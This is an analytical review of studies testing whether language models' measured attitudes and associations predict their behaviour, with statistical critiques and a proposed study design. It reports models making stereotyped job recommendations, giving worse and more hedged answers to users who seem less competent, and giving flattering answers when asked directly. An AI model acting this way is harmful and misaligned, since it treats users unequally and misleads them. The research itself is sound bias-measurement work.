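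GPT-4 did very well on the explicit tests. When BBQ questions lacked the information needed to answer them, it correctly said so 98 percent of the time. But its answers on the word-assignment task followed gender stereotypes. In one typical answer, it assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The bias score for this answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, out of a maximum of 1.

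For the decisions, the model wrote short profiles of two people from different groups and then chose between them. For example, GPT-4 described a Black and a White job candidate and recommended one to apply for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive position.

Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, both measures showed significant bias on average. Dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of the number of answers gives effect sizes:

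word assignment: 76.39 / √33,600 = 0.42

decisions: 36.25 / √26,529 = 0.22

The first is small to medium by the usual conventions, and the second is small. If each answer was a single choice between two options, 0.22 means about 61 percent of decisions went against the disadvantaged group.

These averages show that both biases exist, but testing whether one predicts the other requires comparing them for each stereotype. Race had the strongest bias on both measures, and the models favoured gay people on both. But Bai and colleagues found no association bias for Asian and Hispanic names, although decisions about these groups were biased. For Buddhism and body weight, they found biased associations but no significant bias in decisions. Larger models tended to have stronger association bias, while decision bias seemed unrelated to model size.

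Bai and colleagues report that word assignments predicted decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did. The model did both tasks in one prompt, so it could read its own word assignments when it made the decision. A model that has just paired "Ben" with "management" may put Ben in charge of a management workshop only because that matches the earlier pairing. Running the two tasks in separate conversations would rule out this explanation.

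Some of the decisions are also hard to distinguish from the word task. In one, the model decides which of two children in a drawing competition, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Behaviour is easier to predict when it is closer to the test, but we learn less from it about how the model would treat the children in other situations. The job recommendations are more informative because they concern a situation that could really happen.

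### Impressions of users

A model's behaviour toward its user may be easier to study, because every conversation provides an example. In *Artificial Impressions*, Nicholas Deas and Kathleen McKeown tested whether three small models represent users as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent, and whether these representations predict the answers users get.

The researchers had each model write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and showed the messages to the same model. When they asked for its impression "of me", as if the user were asking, its answers matched the intended traits 48 to 57 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The models nearly always called the user warm and competent. When the researchers asked about the author of a text instead, the answers matched 60 to 81 percent of the time. Linear probes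 on the hidden states were more accurate, at 80 to 90 percent for warmth and 75 to 85 percent for competence.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled messages and the prompted models had no examples. But the result fits the other evidence that models give flattering answers when asked directly.

Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. A larger Llama model rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 9, and the researchers counted hedging words. They fitted regressions that also included the lengths of the message and the answer. Converting their coefficients into multipliers gives the effect of moving a probe's output from 0 (certainly cold or incompetent) to 1 (certainly warm or competent):

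| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a higher quality rating, warmth | ×2.9 | ×1.6 | ×2.1 |
| Odds of a higher quality rating, competence | ×2.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.4 |
| Hedging words, warmth | ×0.63 | ×0.87 | ×1.49 |
| Hedging words, competence | ×0.35 | ×0.31 | ×0.50 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except that of warmth on hedging in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Users whose messages seemed competent got better answers, with half to two-thirds fewer hedges. The differences between typical users will be smaller, because few messages are at opposite ends of both scales.

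Messages differ in much more than the impression they make. A clear, polite question may be easier to answer well than a rude or confused one, whatever impression the model forms of its author. The tone of the question may also have influenced the model that rated the answers. One could separate these explanations by asking the same question in different styles. Deas and McKeown have suitable texts in African American Language, with counterparts in the English typical of White Americans. The probes rated the African American versions as significantly less competent and slightly less warm. If answers to these versions also contained more hedges, that would be much better evidence that impressions affect answers, and it would also be evidence of unequal treatment.

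### A weak correlation across 24 models

The main evidence that measured attitudes don't predict what models do comes from *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025). It compared 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on three measures of altruism. In an association task, the models sorted words such as "greedy" and "generous" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". In a choice task, they picked the selfish or the unselfish option in 17 situations, such as whether a friend with a free Saturday should relax or help a neighbour move. They also rated their own altruism on a questionnaire.

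| Correlation across models | *r* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Associations and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Self-ratings and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |
| Associations and self-ratings | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |

Andric concludes that associations do not predict behaviour. The confidence interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes correlations of both zero and 0.5. Even if the true correlation were 0.3, which is higher than the IAT achieves in people, a study of 24 models would have only about a 29 percent chance of finding a significant result. An 80 percent chance would require about 85 models. Andric's pilot, which found a correlation of −0.63 with eight models, shows how unstable estimates from such small samples are.

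The association scores also had little room to vary. The maximum was 1, the average was 0.87, and 42 percent of the models scored above 0.9. This is called a ceiling effect. A test on which nearly everyone gets full marks can't identify the best student, even if some students are much better than others. Restricting the range of scores lowers a correlation by a predictable amount:

*r*′ = *r*·*u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²·*u*²)

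where *r* is the correlation over the full range and *u* is the share of the original spread that remains. If the full correlation is 0.5 and half the spread is left, the result is 0.25 / √0.8125 = 0.28. A ceiling compresses scores somewhat differently from this formula, but it has a similar effect.

The measure of the models' choices was also coarse. Each of the 17 situations counted for 5.9 percentage points, and the standard deviation between models was 8.8 points, so typical models differed by one or two situations. The 24 models were also not fully independent, since seven came from OpenAI and four from Google.

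The most serious problem is the content of the association task, which a larger sample would not fix. "Altruistic" and "charitable" describe people who act in others' interests, and "selfish" and "self-serving" describe people who don't. A model can sort these words correctly by knowing what they mean, so it could score 1 without any disposition to help others. Andric acknowledges that the task measures semantic associations. The weak correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether better measures of attitude would predict behaviour.

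(Andric also reports that models overestimate their altruism, because their self-ratings average 77.5 percent and their unselfish choices 65.6 percent. But the first figure is a position on a seven-point scale and the second is a share of choices. Nothing says that a model at 77.5 percent of the scale should make the unselfish choice 77.5 percent of the time.)

### Three questions about prediction

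Whether attitudes "predict behaviour" can mean at least three things:

- Do the scores rank models? If model A has a higher score for nurses than model B, does A treat nurses better than B does?
- Do the scores rank targets within one model? If a model has a higher score for nurses than for clerks, does it treat nurses better than clerks?
- Does changing the score change the behaviour?

The answers can differ. Here are invented scores for three models, with the warmth of the references they write for members of three occupations:

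| | Evaluation of clerks, teachers, nurses | Average | Warmth toward clerks, teachers, nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| Model B | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Model C | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |

Within each model, evaluation predicts warmth perfectly. But the correlation across the models' averages is −1, since the model with the lowest ratings writes the warmest references. A researcher who pooled all nine pairs of numbers would get a correlation of zero and might conclude that attitudes are unrelated to behaviour.

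This could easily happen with real models. Some models rate everything higher than others do, and some write more effusively about everyone. These habits may be unrelated, but both affect comparisons between models. Comparing targets within a single model removes their effects.

Andric's study addresses only the ranking of models, just as most IAT studies address only the ranking of people. Deas and McKeown's results concern different users of the same model. Bai and colleagues' data bear on both kinds of ranking, and in them attitudes and behaviour agree better across stereotypes than across models. The evidence is thus more favourable for ranking targets, though it has the problems of shared prompts and differing messages. Ranking targets is relevant to discrimination, which is unequal treatment by the same model, while choosing between two chatbots requires ranking models.

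Neither kind of ranking shows that attitudes cause behaviour. The blog Replication Index argues that a correlation of 0.1 between IAT scores and behaviour is not evidence that whatever the test measures affects behaviour. In a language model, the same news reports about crime could produce both a low score for a group and cold letters about its members. Moving the group's vector might then not change the letters.

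Katô and Miyao's experiment shows that how well measured attitudes predict what models do depends on the task. Changing the associations of job words changed how programs interpreted pronouns, but similar changes had little consistent effect on hate speech detection. The best evidence in language models comes from steering, where adding the emotion vectors that tracked Claude's preferences also shifted those preferences.

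A model can show no bias when its attitudes are tested and still become biased later through its own choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models form new biases as they explore. For example, suppose a model assigns work to people from two unfamiliar groups. If the first person from one group happens to do well, the model may keep choosing that group and never discover that the other is just as good.

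### Whether potency adds anything

None of these studies was designed to test whether potency predicts anything that evaluation does not. If potency doesn't, researchers could skip measuring it.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, come closest to testing the effect of power. They had six models simulate conversations between people of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher or a bishop and a priest. Human judges agreed that one person had higher status in 96.5 percent of the pairs they checked.

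Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than others do. Four of the six models reproduced this, most clearly GPT-4.1. "I" and related words made up 2.32 percent of the words spoken by its low-status characters and 1.66 percent of those spoken by its high-status characters. For "we" and related words, the shares were 2.94 percent and 3.66 percent. For the two Llama models, the differences were below 0.2 percentage points.

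The researchers also measured language coordination, the tendency to adopt a conversation partner's style. They counted how many of eight features, such as articles and prepositions, a speaker used at a rate closer to the partner's usual rate than to the speaker's own. People of lower status tend to adapt more. The models' low-status characters also adapted more, but by less than one feature out of eight, and the differences were not statistically significant.

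Status had its most consistent effect on persuasion. One character tried to change the other's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

| Share of successful attempts | Low-status persuader | High-status persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Phi | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

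High-status characters did better in every model, by between 1.6 and 6.4 points. This would be expected if potency affects persuasion, but Vijjini and colleagues assigned status through the roles and did not measure how good or powerful the models consider them. A model may rate a head coach as both better and more powerful than an assistant coach, so evaluation could explain some of the difference. The same model also wrote both sides, and may have given the high-status characters better arguments. Rating all the roles on evaluation, potency and activity would allow a regression of persuasion on the differences between the two speakers' ratings, but this would require more than fourteen pairs of roles.

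The regressions in *Artificial Impressions* offer another clue. If evaluation and potency are the diagonals of warmth and competence, as in Kervyn and colleagues' picture, one can convert the coefficients with the same formulas as a group's scores. For hedging in OLMo, the coefficients for competence and warmth are −0.69 and 0.40, so evaluation gets (−0.69 + 0.40)/√2 = −0.21 and potency (−0.69 − 0.40)/√2 = −0.77. The full results are:

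| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality, evaluation | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Answer quality, potency | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Hedging, evaluation | −1.07 | −0.93 | −0.21 |
| Hedging, potency | −0.42 | −0.74 | −0.77 |

Evaluation accounts for nearly all of the relation between measured attitudes and answer quality. Potency matters for hedging in all three models, and in OLMo it matters far more than evaluation, so a researcher who measured only evaluation would miss most of the relation there. Users who come across as strong seem to get more definite answers than equally likeable users who come across as weak. The conversion is rough because the diagonals fit only approximately, and the coefficients for the smallest model are quite uncertain. But the results suggest that whether potency is worth measuring depends on the behaviour being predicted.

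### An adequate test

A better test would concentrate on ranking targets within a model. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would then take 85 targets instead of 85 models. It is easy to list 85 occupations or nationalities, while 85 unrelated language models may not exist. Some targets should be invented groups, for which the model can't have memorised ratings. Repeating the test on several models would show whether the result is general.

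The researcher would first measure evaluation, potency and activity for every target, using both prompted ratings and projections of hidden states. They would then observe the model's behaviour in separate conversations that contain no rating scales or adjective lists. The model might write references, answer complaints, or divide a budget between applicants, with the same facts for every target. Judges would score the results with the group names removed, since otherwise the judges' own attitudes could create a correlation between the measured attitudes and the scores.

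Both the targets and the tasks need to be split. A regression such as

behaviour = *b*₀ + *b*₁·E + *b*₂·P + *b*₃·A

would learn its weights from half of the targets and some of the tasks, then predict the model's behaviour toward the other targets on tasks it has not seen. Comparing these predictions with those of an equation that contains only E would show whether potency and activity are worth measuring, because useless predictors improve only the fit to old data. To test for a cause, the researcher could then steer the model along each axis and check whether behaviour on the held-out tasks changes more than it does with random directions.

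The last comparison is with the model's self-reports. In people, self-reports predict behaviour about as well as the IAT does, and in Andric's study the models' self-ratings correlated with their choices at least as well as their associations did. But older models' bets contradicted their stated trust in algorithms. The researcher should therefore ask the model how it rates each group and how it expects to treat that group's members, and include these answers as competing predictors.

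How much a hidden-state score adds depends on its overlap with the model's answers. If the answers correlate with behaviour at *r*₁, the score at *r*₂, and the two with each other at *r*₁₂, together they explain

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2·*r*₁·*r*₂·*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Suppose the model's answers correlate with its behaviour at 0.5 and the attitude score correlates with it at 0.4. The answers alone explain 25 percent of the variance in behaviour. Adding the score raises this to 41 percent if the two predictors are uncorrelated, but only to 28 percent if they correlate with each other at 0.5. If they correlate at 0.8, the figure stays at 25 percent, so the score adds nothing to what asking the model already predicts, even though it still correlates with behaviour at 0.4.
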